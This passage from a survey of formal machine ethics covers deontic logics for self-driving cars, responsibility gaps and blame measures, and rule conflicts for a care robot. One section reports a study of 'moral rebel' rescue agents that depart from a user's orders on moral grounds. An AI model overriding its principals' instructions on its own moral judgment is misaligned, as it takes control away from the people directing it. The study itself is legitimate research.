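| 1. Do not hit someone from behind | The car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead |
| 2. Do not cut in recklessly | The car ought to see to it that any cut-in is not reckless |
| 3. Right of way is given, not taken | Each car ought to see to it that it proceeds only if it has right of way, and the group ought to give right of way to someone |
| 6. You need not wait forever for a perfect gap | A car that wants to change lanes may refrain from deliberately waiting for right of way |

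They left out rule 4, on being careful where visibility is poor, and rule 5, on avoiding an accident when doing so wouldn't cause another, because they found both too vague.

The formal version of Rule 1 requires a car to guarantee that it will never hit the car ahead. A car can rarely guarantee this, so it would keep violating the rule in a trivial way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas offer a weaker version, that the car ought not to *deliberately ensure* a collision. But this version would permit tailgating, which doesn't ensure a collision because the car in front may never brake.

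The second half of rule 3 is an addition, without which all the cars could wait forever. The first half originally said that a car ought not to take right of way, meaning that it ought not to proceed when the others haven't all given way. But if a car slides forward on a wet road, it cannot avoid proceeding, so it can comply only by making everyone else give way. This was considered unreasonable, and the wording was changed to the version in the table. However, "if I don't have right of way, I don't proceed" is equivalent to "I have right of way or I don't proceed". If the car cannot help proceeding, the same derivation requires it to secure right of way, so the new wording doesn't remove the problem.

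Their main criticism concerns accidents between other cars. Under the proposal, a self-driving car is responsible only for potential accidents between itself and another car. But a car that brakes repeatedly may cause the driver behind to brake too, and a third car may then hit the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret the proposal as letting a car refrain from refraining from facilitating such an accident. In the logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing:

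$$[\alpha\,\textit{dstit}: \neg[\alpha\,\textit{dstit}: \neg[\alpha\,\textit{dstit}: \varphi]]] \equiv [\alpha\,\textit{dstit}: \varphi]$$

So they conclude that the proposal allows cars to facilitate accidents between others.

The conclusion is plausible, but the formula doesn't quite express it. The operator *dstit* means that the car's choice guarantees the accident, whereas repeated braking only makes one more likely, since the third driver may keep enough distance. The proof therefore covers a car that makes a crash between others inevitable, but not the examples that motivate it. The omitted Rule 5 might also forbid some of this behaviour.

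### Checking which duties a controller has

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote the first model checker for this logic. Its input is an automaton, a diagram of the car's states and actions in which each transition has a numerical weight. To test whether the car ought to see to it that $A$, the program works as follows:

1. For each action the car could take now, it builds a copy of the automaton that starts with that action.
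2. It computes the lowest and highest value of any run of that copy.
3. It discards an action if another action's lowest value is above its highest.
4. It uses an ordinary model checker to test whether every run that starts with a remaining action satisfies $A$.

A positive result shows only that the car has the duty. To fulfil it, the car must also choose one of the best actions.

The third step, which compares ranges, is coarser than the definition when the model contains several agents. In the merge example, the ranges are 0 to 10 for merging, 0 to 7 for swerving and 5 to 6 for waiting. No range lies wholly above another, so the program would discard none of these actions, and even the duty not to swerve would disappear. Comparing ranges is correct only if the model treats B's behaviour as chance.

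They tested a controller for joining and leaving a highway, adapted from a 2004 design by Alain Girault. No cars collide if every car uses Girault's controller, but the model checker found that a car using it had no duty to avoid collisions, except in the state where it has aborted its entry. A reckless driver without the controller could always hit the car, so none of the car's actions guaranteed safety. Even on the condition that no collision happens, the car had no duty to prevent one. The condition limits which histories the program compares, but the best action must still guarantee safety in all of that action's histories.

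They then changed the model so that a crash could happen only if the car refused to yield and a second driver was aggressive. They also tried two sets of weights. The results at the point where the car passes the entry are these:

| Statement | Original | Modified, yielding is best | Modified, not yielding is also best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ought to avoid a crash at the next step | No | Yes | No |
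| It may refrain from deliberately waiting for right of way | Yes | No | Yes |
| It may deliberately ensure that it doesn't wait | No | No | Yes |

The "yes" for the original controller in the second row is trivial. That car always waits for right of way, so its waiting never counts as deliberate.

Only the weights differ between the last two columns, so whoever sets the weights decides whether the car has a duty to avoid a crash. Changing the weights can also have side effects. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagined the car as an ambulance, the original controller permitted it to leave the highway early, but weights that favoured courteous driving removed this permission. In *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2022) later argued that choosing utilities implicitly embeds ethical values, which designers need to make explicit. A model checker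 helps by showing engineers which duties a new set of weights creates or removes.

An engineer could also try to learn the duties from drivers who obey them. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) describes such an experiment at a pedestrian crossing. The observed drivers entered only on green, with no emergency vehicle around and no pedestrian closer than three metres. But observations of good drivers don't cover every situation where a driver might go wrong, so the method also uses a rule written by an expert.

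### When safety depends on everyone

A general objection to dominance reasoning is that it yields few duties when a good outcome depends on coordination, because no agent can guarantee that outcome alone. For example, the logic ignores probabilities, so one reckless driver in a million is enough to remove a self-driving car's duty to avoid collisions.

The result is accurate in one respect, since no car can guarantee by itself that it will prevent every crash. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call avoiding collisions a group task. At the merge, A and B together ought to choose the outcome worth 10. But this group duty doesn't give either car a duty to do its part, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the relation between group and individual duties to future work. Most people would say that A ought to do what it reasonably can to avoid a crash, but the logic cannot express "reasonably".

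With shared values, the individual duties that remain never rule out the best joint outcome. They can if each agent has its own values. Shea-Blymyer describes a game in which two agents each have two shoes that don't make a pair, and each decides how many to give to the other. If both keep everything, each gets a payoff of 2, and if both give one shoe, each gets 3. But whatever one agent does, the other does best by keeping both shoes. Under dominance reasoning, both therefore ought to keep their shoes, even though both would be better off if each gave one.

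*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) replaces dominance with expected value and treats all other agents as part of chance. At the merge, let $p$ be the probability that B makes room. Merging is then worth $10p$ and waiting $6 - p$, so A ought to merge if $p$ is above about 0.55. This threshold is alarmingly low for risking a crash because a crash is given the mild value of 0. If a crash is instead valued at −1,000, A ought to merge only if $p$ is above about 0.995.

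Expected value thus gives A a duty in almost every case, but it requires the probabilities that dominance reasoning avoided. It also stops treating B as an agent with duties of its own. For traffic, it seems better to compromise by assuming that other drivers obey certain stated rules, deriving each car's duties under that assumption, and having the car monitor whether it holds. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's modified controller is a step toward this, since it limits how the second driver can cause a crash.

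### Labelled actions and recorded decisions

Ghosh and Smith (2025) use deontic terms more simply in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*. They label each action of an unmanned aircraft taxiing to take-off as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. For example, turning right at a certain distance is forbidden if there is an obstacle there. Their program deletes the transitions that involve forbidden actions, and a standard model checker then checks properties such as whether some path leads to take-off. With 3 to 40 obstacles, each query took 41 to 116 milliseconds.

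The method is fast, but an aircraft in this model cannot do anything forbidden, so the model, like the formula $\Box\,\textit{distance}$, cannot represent what the aircraft ought to do after a violation. The queries also don't test whether the aircraft performs its obligatory actions, because an aircraft that takes off on *some* path may stay parked on others.

Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, apply obligations to whole prediction systems and define fairness as not using sensitive attributes such as race or gender. They used Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of formulas can be true together, to check recorded decisions from COMPAS and a loan system against five properties each. They report that COMPAS failed three and the loan system two. They note that this tests the recorded decisions, not the inner workings of either system.

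The formulas, however, often don't express the intended duties. One property forbids the loan system to base decisions on gender:

$$\neg P(\textit{female} \rightarrow \textit{approved})$$

Under the standard definitions, forbidding a conditional means requiring its first part to be true and its second part to be false. The formula therefore requires every applicant to be a woman whom the system rejects, which is a test any reasonable lender would fail.

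A COMPAS property is meant to require assessments that don't use race, but the proof that Priya and Rao show tests whether the entry recording reoffending is positive for everyone who is not African-American. The property therefore fails if even one such person did not reoffend, whatever COMPAS predicted.

The loan system's other failure is more informative. Applicants with similar credit scores and incomes should get the same decision, but some didn't. Priya and Rao attribute this to gender, but the formula doesn't include gender, and the applicants may have differed in other relevant ways, such as their debts. To test for discrimination, one would need to compare the system's decisions when only the applicant's gender changes.

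### Duties that conflict

In dominance act utilitarianism, duties never conflict, since no choice can guarantee both $A$ and its opposite. Shea-Blymyer considers this a weakness because it leaves no room for true moral dilemmas. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) study agents whose duties do conflict and which may depart from a user's orders on moral grounds.

In their main example, a user orders a rescue vehicle to save John. Sheila is closer, but if the vehicle picks her up first, John will die. There are also hazard zones that the vehicle is not supposed to enter. The researchers compared five agents in 1,000 random scenarios, each with five victims on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The most cautious, the "dutiful" agent, makes a detour to a victim $v$ only if three conditions hold:

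$$\textit{Allowed}(s,v) \land \textit{CanStillSucceed}(s,v) \land U(s') > U(s)$$

That is, $v$ is not in a hazard zone, the agent can still save the person it was sent for, and picking up $v$ leads to a state $s'$ with higher utility than the present state $s$. The other agents lack one or more of these checks. In the version where entering a hazard zone breaks a rule but costs no extra time, they achieved the following:

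| Agent | Makes detours for others | Avoids hazard zones | Protects its assignment | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 51% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81% |

The dutiful agent also saved more people on average (1.54) than the utilitarian-deontic one (1.36). Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral rebellion, and that the dutiful agent has the best overall balance.

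The utilitarian agent's poor results are weak evidence against utilitarianism, because the agent calculates utility only up to the moment when it picks up the extra victim and so usually doesn't count John's later death. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would have counted it.

The rule against entering hazard zones also leads to deaths. The amoral agent, which does not follow the rule, saved every assigned victim, while the deontic and dutiful agents lost 19 percent of theirs. The zones cover nearly a fifth of the grid, so most of the victims who died were probably inside one, where the two agents would not go. In this version, entering a zone harms nobody and takes no extra time.

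Much like Ethan, the dutiful agent resolves conflicts through a fixed order of priority: the hazard rule first, then its assignment, then other victims. It always obeys orders about whom to save first, so it would leave any number of strangers to die if saving them meant failing John.

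## Dividing responsibility among several agents

If the two cars at the merge collide, the owner of car A can say that B should have made room, and the owner of B can say that A should have waited. Under dominance reasoning, neither car had a duty to avoid the crash, so that reasoning can't settle the dispute. Researchers have therefore looked for definitions that identify who is responsible for a bad joint outcome, and for ways to design systems so that at least one agent is always responsible. Most of these definitions concern causal power, meaning what an agent could have changed. Moral blame also depends on what the agent knew, what it intended and what it would have had to sacrifice to prevent the outcome.

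### The power to prevent

An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it, whatever the others did. Both cars at the merge are responsible for a crash in this sense, because A could have ruled it out by waiting and B could have ruled it out by making room.

The definition comes from the philosophical principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects it with everyday excuses such as "I had no choice". Harry Frankfurt named the principle in 1969 to attack it. In his counterexample, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him if he wavers. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not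 have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible.

The principle makes the ability to do otherwise necessary for responsibility, but the formal definition also makes the ability to prevent an outcome sufficient. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a real accident that shows the difference. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry that was too heavy to stop in time hit his car from behind. The uncle could have prevented the collision by driving on, but at that point the lorry driver could not have prevented it. Under the definition, only the uncle is responsible, although few people would blame him. If the model also included the lorry driver's earlier choice of how closely to follow, the driver would be responsible too.

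### Two factories and a river

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses an example adapted from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Factories A and B can each dump their waste into a river, and 15 kg of waste kills the fish. Suppose both dump at the same time.

| Waste at A | Waste at B | Counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | A and B |
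| 20 kg | 20 kg | Nobody |

In the last row, neither factory could have guaranteed that the fish would live, because the other might have dumped 20 kg anyway. This is a responsibility gap, a bad outcome of joint action for which no single agent counts as responsible under a given definition.

The gap remains even if A dumps and B doesn't. A's waste is then a but-for cause of the deaths, since the fish would have lived without it. But-for causation holds B's actual behaviour fixed, whereas counterfactual responsibility requires that A could have prevented the deaths whatever B did. A therefore escapes responsibility because B could have dumped too, even though B didn't, much as Black's readiness to intervene would excuse Jones. Gaps of this kind result from the definition, and people could still reasonably blame A.

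One way to shrink the gap is to have the factories decide in turn, with A going first and B seeing what A has done. If only B dumps, B is now responsible, because it knew that A had not dumped and could have kept the river clean. But if A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and when A acted, it still could not have guaranteed their survival.

### Responsibility for the gap

Jiang and Naumov close the remaining gap by asking who could have prevented *the gap*. If A had not dumped, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for killing them. A is therefore second-order responsible for the deaths, because it could have guaranteed that somebody would answer for them. With 20 kg at each factory, the results are these:

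| Who dumps | But-for cause | Responsible if they act at once | Responsible if A goes first | Second-order responsible if A goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | A | Nobody | Nobody | A |
| Only B | B | Nobody | B | Nobody |
| Both | Neither | Nobody | Nobody | A |

To compute this, a program needs a formula $\gamma$ that states which combinations of acts are acceptable. Here it is $\neg(p_a \lor p_b)$, where $p_a$ means that A dumps and $p_b$ that B does. If the agents act in the order 1 to $n$ and $v_i$ stands for agent $i$'s act, agent $i$ is responsible when this holds:

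$$R_i = \neg\gamma \land \exists v_i\, \forall v_{i+1} \dots \forall v_n\, \gamma$$

Agent $i$ is responsible when the agents have violated the constraint and, given what the earlier agents did, $i$ had an act that would have ensured the constraint was met whatever the later agents did. For second-order responsibility, the program replaces "the constraint is violated" with "the constraint is violated and nobody is responsible for it".

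The gap can reappear at the second order. If three factories each hold 20 kg and act in the order A, B, C, nobody is second-order responsible when A dumps, because A could not have guaranteed that B would refrain. A is third-order responsible instead. Jiang and Naumov prove that with $n$ agents who each act once, somebody is always responsible at order $n$ or below, provided that at least one combination of acts is acceptable. This is because if everyone but the last agent plays their part in an acceptable combination, the last agent can prevent the harm and is responsible for failing to. The second-to-last agent could have put the last one in that position, and so on back to the first.

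Some systems need fewer orders than agents, so a designer might want to know whether two, for example, are enough. Jiang and Naumov show that deciding whether order $d$ closes the gap is $\Pi_{2d+1}$-complete. For $d = 1$, the question is whether *for every* unacceptable combination of acts *there exists* an agent with an act that would have secured the constraint *for all* later acts. This question alternates between "for every" and "there exists" in three layers, and each further order adds two more. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can answer such questions in time polynomial in the size of the description. A program can still check a small system by brute force, such as one with three factories, which has only eight combinations.

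### What the higher orders establish

Second-order responsibility matches a real moral complaint in some institutions. In Jiang and Naumov's example, nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If not, the chair, whose job was to assign reviewers, is second-order responsible.

In the factory example, A is correctly held responsible, but for an odd reason. People would blame A for poisoning the river, not for failing to make B accountable. When both factories dump, B is not responsible at any order, even though it dumped as much as A. If B had gone first, the same conduct would have made B responsible and excused A, so the method's verdict depends on when an agent acts as well as what it does.

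Jiang and Naumov prefer higher-order responsibility to group responsibility, which assigns blame to the smallest group that could have prevented the harm together. Suppose that all three factories hold 20 kg, A refrains, and B and C dump. Under group responsibility, B and C are jointly to blame, so each can blame the other, while only B is second-order responsible. But higher-order responsibility doesn't always prevent this. Suppose that A and B hold 10 kg each, C holds 20 kg, and they act in that order. If A and B both dump, nobody is counterfactually responsible, because neither could have stopped C from killing the fish and C could no longer save them. But either A or B could have prevented this gap by refraining, so both are second-order responsible and can blame each other.

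### Ensuring an outcome

Responsibility can also be defined as having *ensured* the outcome. The stit models used for self-driving cars can express this for a single choice, but what ensuring means is less clear in a sequence of choices. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who neglects a dying patient for six days and on the seventh gives a treatment that is certain to work. The treatment removes the last possibility of death, but the doctor deserves no praise for ensuring the recovery, because the patient could have died on any of the earlier days.

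Shi therefore requires that the agent could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last possibility of any other outcome. Shi applies these conditions to a clemency procedure that Montana used, in which a board could refuse a prisoner's petition or recommend it to the governor, who made the final decision.

| What happens | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for ensuring it |
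|---|---|---|
| The board refuses, and the prisoner stays in prison | Nobody | The board |
| The board recommends clemency, the governor refuses, and the prisoner stays in prison | The governor | The governor |
| Both agree, and the prisoner goes free | The board and the governor | Nobody |

The first row matters most if the prisoner is innocent. The board could not have freed the prisoner on its own, since the governor might have refused, so there is a counterfactual gap. But the board ensured that the prisoner stayed in prison, which seems a good reason to hold it responsible.

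The two definitions together cover every outcome of this procedure, but Shi proves that they leave gaps in some others. Suppose a clerk first decides whether a petition goes to the board or to a judge who can decide alone. The clerk picks the board, and the board refuses. The clerk could not have guaranteed release, because the judge might also have refused. The board could not have guaranteed it either. At the start, the board also had no power to ensure that the prisoner stayed in prison, because the clerk could have sent the petition to the judge, so nobody is responsible under either definition. Shi introduced the hierarchy of higher-order gaps and proves that responsibility of a high enough order also fills gaps like this one.

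Neither definition depends on what the agents knew. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a version that does. Agents are *strategically* responsible only if they had the power to avoid the outcome and knew it. If they had the power but may not have known, they are only *causally* responsible. Causal responsibility matches but-for causation when one translates a causal model into a game. A board that refused clemency because someone had hidden the evidence of innocence from it would have a defence that the table above leaves out.

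### Designs that always leave one agent responsible

A system can also have too many responsible agents. In a diffusion of responsibility, several agents are responsible for the same outcome, which makes it easy for each to blame the others or wait for them to act. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate this with the United States Constitution. Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for its failure. (The model treats Congress as a single agent and so ignores the two-thirds majority that an override requires.)

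Naumov and Tao prove that when two agents act one after another and see all earlier moves, diffusion can be avoided only if one of them is a dictator, able to secure any result from the start. With more agents, the mechanism must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every course of events reaches a point where one agent can choose any result alone. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) contains a matching result that the mechanisms it covers are free of gaps if and only if they are elected dictatorships. Naumov and Tao's theorem does not cover a secret majority vote, because people vote without seeing one another's choices. Such a vote usually avoids diffusion, since no voter can guarantee the result, but for the same reason it leaves nobody responsible.

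These theorems are strict partly because they require a responsible agent for good results as well as bad ones. Jiang and Naumov consider only violations of a constraint. Under this restriction, two factories with 10 kg each have no responsibility gap, because both are responsible if the fish die. Neither factory is a dictator, because neither can kill the fish alone.

A designer who wants to avoid both gaps and diffusion is again left with dictators. Suppose each agent acts once, and one of them can guarantee a good outcome but leaves it open. If the outcome is bad, whoever made the last decisive choice could also have prevented it, so at least two agents are responsible. Now suppose no agent so far could have guaranteed a good outcome, and the next agent, who can't either, makes a bad one certain. Then nobody is responsible. The only designs left are those in which one agent's choice settles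 the outcome each time.

Jiang and Naumov's example of a salsa team shows how the order of decisions can produce such a design. Ann, Bob and Charles each pick a red, white or blue costume, and the judges disqualify the team unless Ann's costume is the same color as at least one of the men's.

| How they choose | Responsible for disqualification |
|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, then Bob, then Charles | Bob and Charles |
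| Bob, then Charles, then Ann | Ann |

For a system with a fixed order, software can check both properties, but the computation grows quickly with the size of the system. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for diffusion is $\Pi_2$-complete and checking for gaps is $\Pi_3$-complete. Checking that a system has neither is $\Pi_2$-complete, and so in this sense easier than checking for gaps alone. These results apply when a formula describes the system. If the description instead lists every course of events, Shi's method takes polynomial time in the length of the list, but the list can be very long, since twenty factories already have over a million combinations of acts.

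### Degrees of blame

All of these definitions give yes-or-no answers and ignore what prevention would have cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be how much less likely the bad outcome $\varphi$ would have been if the agent had done $a'$ instead of $a$, or 0 if it would not have been less likely. Let $c$ be the cost of an act. Then:

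$$db_N(a,\varphi) = \max_{a'}\; \delta_{a,a',\varphi} \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}$$

The number $N$ must exceed the cost of every act, and the larger it is, the less costs excuse the agent. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, $\delta$ is 1, but the cost can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't require the probabilities to describe the agent's own beliefs. A drunk driver may sincerely think that driving is safe, so a judge should use the beliefs the driver ought to have had. Choosing which beliefs to use is a moral decision, as is choosing $N$.

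Blameworthiness in this technical sense is not moral responsibility, which they think also requires causation and intention. A person who diverts a runaway trolley onto one victim to save five is fully blameworthy for that death under the formula, since the victim would otherwise have lived. The person's defense is that they did not intend the death. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome in this account if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome.

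The formula also fails for groups. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if ten or more overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each thinks their own restraint would change almost nothing. All of them overfish and together wipe out the fish, but the formula gives each a blameworthiness near 0.

### Sharing out a group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from what a group could have achieved by coordinating. They define a group's blameworthiness in the same way as an individual's, except that the cost includes the cost of coordination. If a group of fishermen shares no language, for example, coordination has a high cost and the group is hardly blameworthy. They divide the blame using the Shapley value from game theory. Each agent's share is the average amount it adds to the group's blameworthiness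 when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. They show that this is the only method that satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the group's total, the agents' names make no difference, and an agent that contributes more to every group's blameworthiness never gets less blame.

Suppose the two factories with 20 kg each are certain to dump, treating the waste would cost each of them 10, and $N$ is 100.

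| Group | Fall in the chance that the fish die | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 20 | $1 \times (100-20)/100 = 0.8$ |

Whichever factory joins first adds 0 and the other adds 0.8, so each gets a share of $(0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4$. Both factories now bear blame, which fills the gap left by counterfactual responsibility and seems closer to what most people would say. If they also had to spend 50 on negotiations, the total would fall to 0.3 and each share to 0.15.

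A less attractive result of this division is that A's blame can fall because B's costs rise. If treatment costs B 30 instead of 10, the group's blameworthiness falls to 0.6 and each share to 0.3. The Shapley value treats the two factories alike because both are indispensable, so B gets no more credit than A for its greater burden.

Friedenberg and Halpern's own example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a good bill. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. Member 1 believed that each of the others had a 60 percent chance of voting yes. She also believed that every member who joined in applying social pressure would raise everyone's chance by 5 points at a cost of 100, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. If all seven had applied pressure, the bill's chance of passing would have risen by 0.453 at a cost of 700. The published group total of 0.390 fits $N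 = 5{,}000$, since $0.453 \times 4{,}300/5{,}000 \approx 0.390$. Here are some of the results:

| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Thought pressure would add only 3 points per person | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 5 | Thought the others had only a 40 percent chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
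| 6 | Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 6 gets some blame even though she voted for the bill, because she could have pressed the others. Member 3 gets slightly more blame than member 1, although the group gets less, because her own vote matters more when pressure works poorly.

Each row uses a different member's beliefs and costs, so the individual figures don't add up to a group total. To divide a single amount of blame among the members, a court would first have to settle on one set of beliefs and costs. Friedenberg and Halpern also note a more basic objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and doesn't divide into amounts due to each one.

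### Two cars on a snowy road

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to systems in which agents act repeatedly and chance affects the results. Mu and Najib state that they don't aim to formalise moral responsibility. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. If they brake, car 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. They crash if neither stops.

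Suppose neither car brakes. For each set of cars, one calculates the probability of a crash if the cars in the set keep to their strategy and the rest do their best to avoid one:

| Cars that keep to their strategy | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ |
| Car 1 | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Car 1's degree of responsibility is the average of what it adds on joining first and on joining second:

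$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 0.12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.2) = 0.64$$

The same calculation gives car 2 a degree of responsibility of 0.24. The two cars' degrees add up to 0.88, which is all of the avoidable risk, since the cars would crash 12 percent of the time even if both braked. Car 1 bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop.

This makes sense as a measure of causal power, but if it were used to measure blame, an agent's neglect could reduce its blame. If car 2 stops badly because its owner never replaced the worn tyres, the tyres reduce its share. The share also depends on the other car's behaviour. If car 1 brakes and car 2 doesn't, the formula gives car 1 a degree of 0 and car 2 only 0.08, a third of its earlier figure for the same choice. Whether a crash actually happens makes no difference, because the calculation uses only the probabilities that follow from the strategies.

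Mu and Najib also define a logic, PATL-SR, for stating requirements about such systems. An engineer can use it to ask whether a group of agents can keep the probability of a crash below some limit, what reward the group can expect, and whether an agent's degree of responsibility under a given strategy stays below a threshold. Mu and Najib prove that a model checker can answer these questions in PSPACE, so its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time may grow exponentially. A similar existing logic without responsibility has the same bound.

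Agents can also take responsibility into account when they choose, if each agent's utility is its ordinary payoff minus $\lambda$ times its degree of responsibility. Mu and Najib show how to compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The computation also stays within PSPACE if the outcome is defined by reaching or avoiding certain states. The designer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much travel time is worth a given share of responsibility for a crash, and an equilibrium can still be dangerous if $\lambda$ is low.

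To apply any of these definitions after an accident, investigators need to know who did what, and often who could have done what. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most deployed systems built on language models don't keep adequate records. In one of its examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third party's tool to fetch sensitive data. The log shows B's request but not that A started the task, so an investigator who relied on it would leave A out of the model.

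## Ethical rules for care robots, from drafting to enforcement

In the examples with factories and rivers, the researchers stipulated which outcomes were acceptable. For a care robot, somebody has to work out which outcomes are acceptable, and the answer may depend on the law, custom and what the person in its care wants. In 2022, Beverley Townsend and others proposed a method for drafting such requirements as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules.

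Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) set out a five-stage process in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. A team lists what the robot can do, elicits rules from stakeholders, checks the rules for faults, builds the robot and verifies it. If the team finds problems at one stage, it can return to an earlier one. If it can't complete a stage, for instance because the stakeholders disagree, it should cancel the robot. Calinescu and colleagues regard such a cancellation as a good outcome.

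Their example is ALMI, a prototype home robot for a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook pasta, and calls emergency support after a fall or in a fire.

### From principles to rules

The first stage produces a list of capabilities, which are either events or measures. An event, such as the robot detecting a person on the floor or calling for support, happens at an instant. A measure, such as whether the user assents to a call, is a value the robot can look up when needed. Capabilities and norms affect each other. A camera raises questions about privacy, and a duty of care requires the robot to have a way to call for help.

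In the second stage, the stakeholders choose principles, find a concrete proxy for each and link the proxy to a capability. For autonomy, the proxy is the user's assent, which the robot detects by voice recognition. The stakeholders then write rules of the form "when this happens, then do that, unless this condition holds, then do something else". Three of ALMI's rules are:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
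|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Inform the user within 10 minutes | The user is occupied: remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | The user is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The user does not assent: do not call for 4 minutes |

### Exceptions to exceptions

A rule can have several exceptions, and a later one can override an earlier one. In an example from Townsend's group, a nursing-home resident asks a robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them, unless the resident is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why, unless the resident is highly distressed, in which case it should open them after all. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this into ordinary logic:

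$$(a \land d \rightarrow o) \land (a \land \neg d \land \neg h \rightarrow n \land s) \land (a \land \neg d \land h \rightarrow o)$$

$a$ means that the resident asks, $d$ that they are dressed and $h$ that they are highly distressed. The robot's possible obligations are to open the curtains ($o$), leave them closed ($n$) and say why ($s$). The logic treats $o$ and $n$ as unrelated symbols, so a set of rules could require both without contradiction unless a programmer adds a rule that they exclude each other.

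In this translation, an exception counts only if all the exceptions before it also hold. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the last exception whose condition holds decide, whether or not the earlier ones hold. Both readings give the same results for the curtains, because a distressed resident who is dressed gets them opened either way. The readings can differ for other rules, so people drafting rules need to know which one the software uses.

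### A fall and a fire

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and then the smoke alarm sounds. Counting in minutes from the fall, R3 forbids a call from 0 to 4. If the alarm sounds at time $s$, R2 requires a call between $s$ and $s+2$. The robot cannot obey both rules if that whole period falls within the ban:

$$s + 2 \leq 4, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \leq 2$$

If the alarm sounds at minute 1, the robot must call by minute 3, when R3 still forbids the call. If the alarm sounds at minute 2.5, the robot can wait until just after minute 4 and still meet the deadline at minute 4.5.

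These figures follow from the rules as printed. In their explanation, Calinescu and colleagues describe a three-minute ban and a conflict whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. But a three-minute ban would make the rules impossible to obey only if the alarm sounded within one minute of the fall.

To resolve the conflict, they shorten the ban to one minute. This works if the fall comes first, but the fire may come first instead:

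| Length of the ban | Fall first: conflict if the alarm sounds | Alarm first, no call yet: conflict if the user falls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes (printed rule) | Within 2 minutes | Within 2 minutes |
| 3 minutes (explanation) | Within 1 minute | Within 2 minutes |
| 1 minute (repaired rule) | Never | 1 to 2 minutes after the alarm |

In the last case, the alarm sounds and the robot delays its call, as R2 allows. Ninety seconds later the user falls and refuses help. The robot is now forbidden to call for a minute, but it must call within thirty seconds. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this conflict. The designers could also add a measure for smoke, so that a refusal no longer forbids a call once the alarm has sounded.

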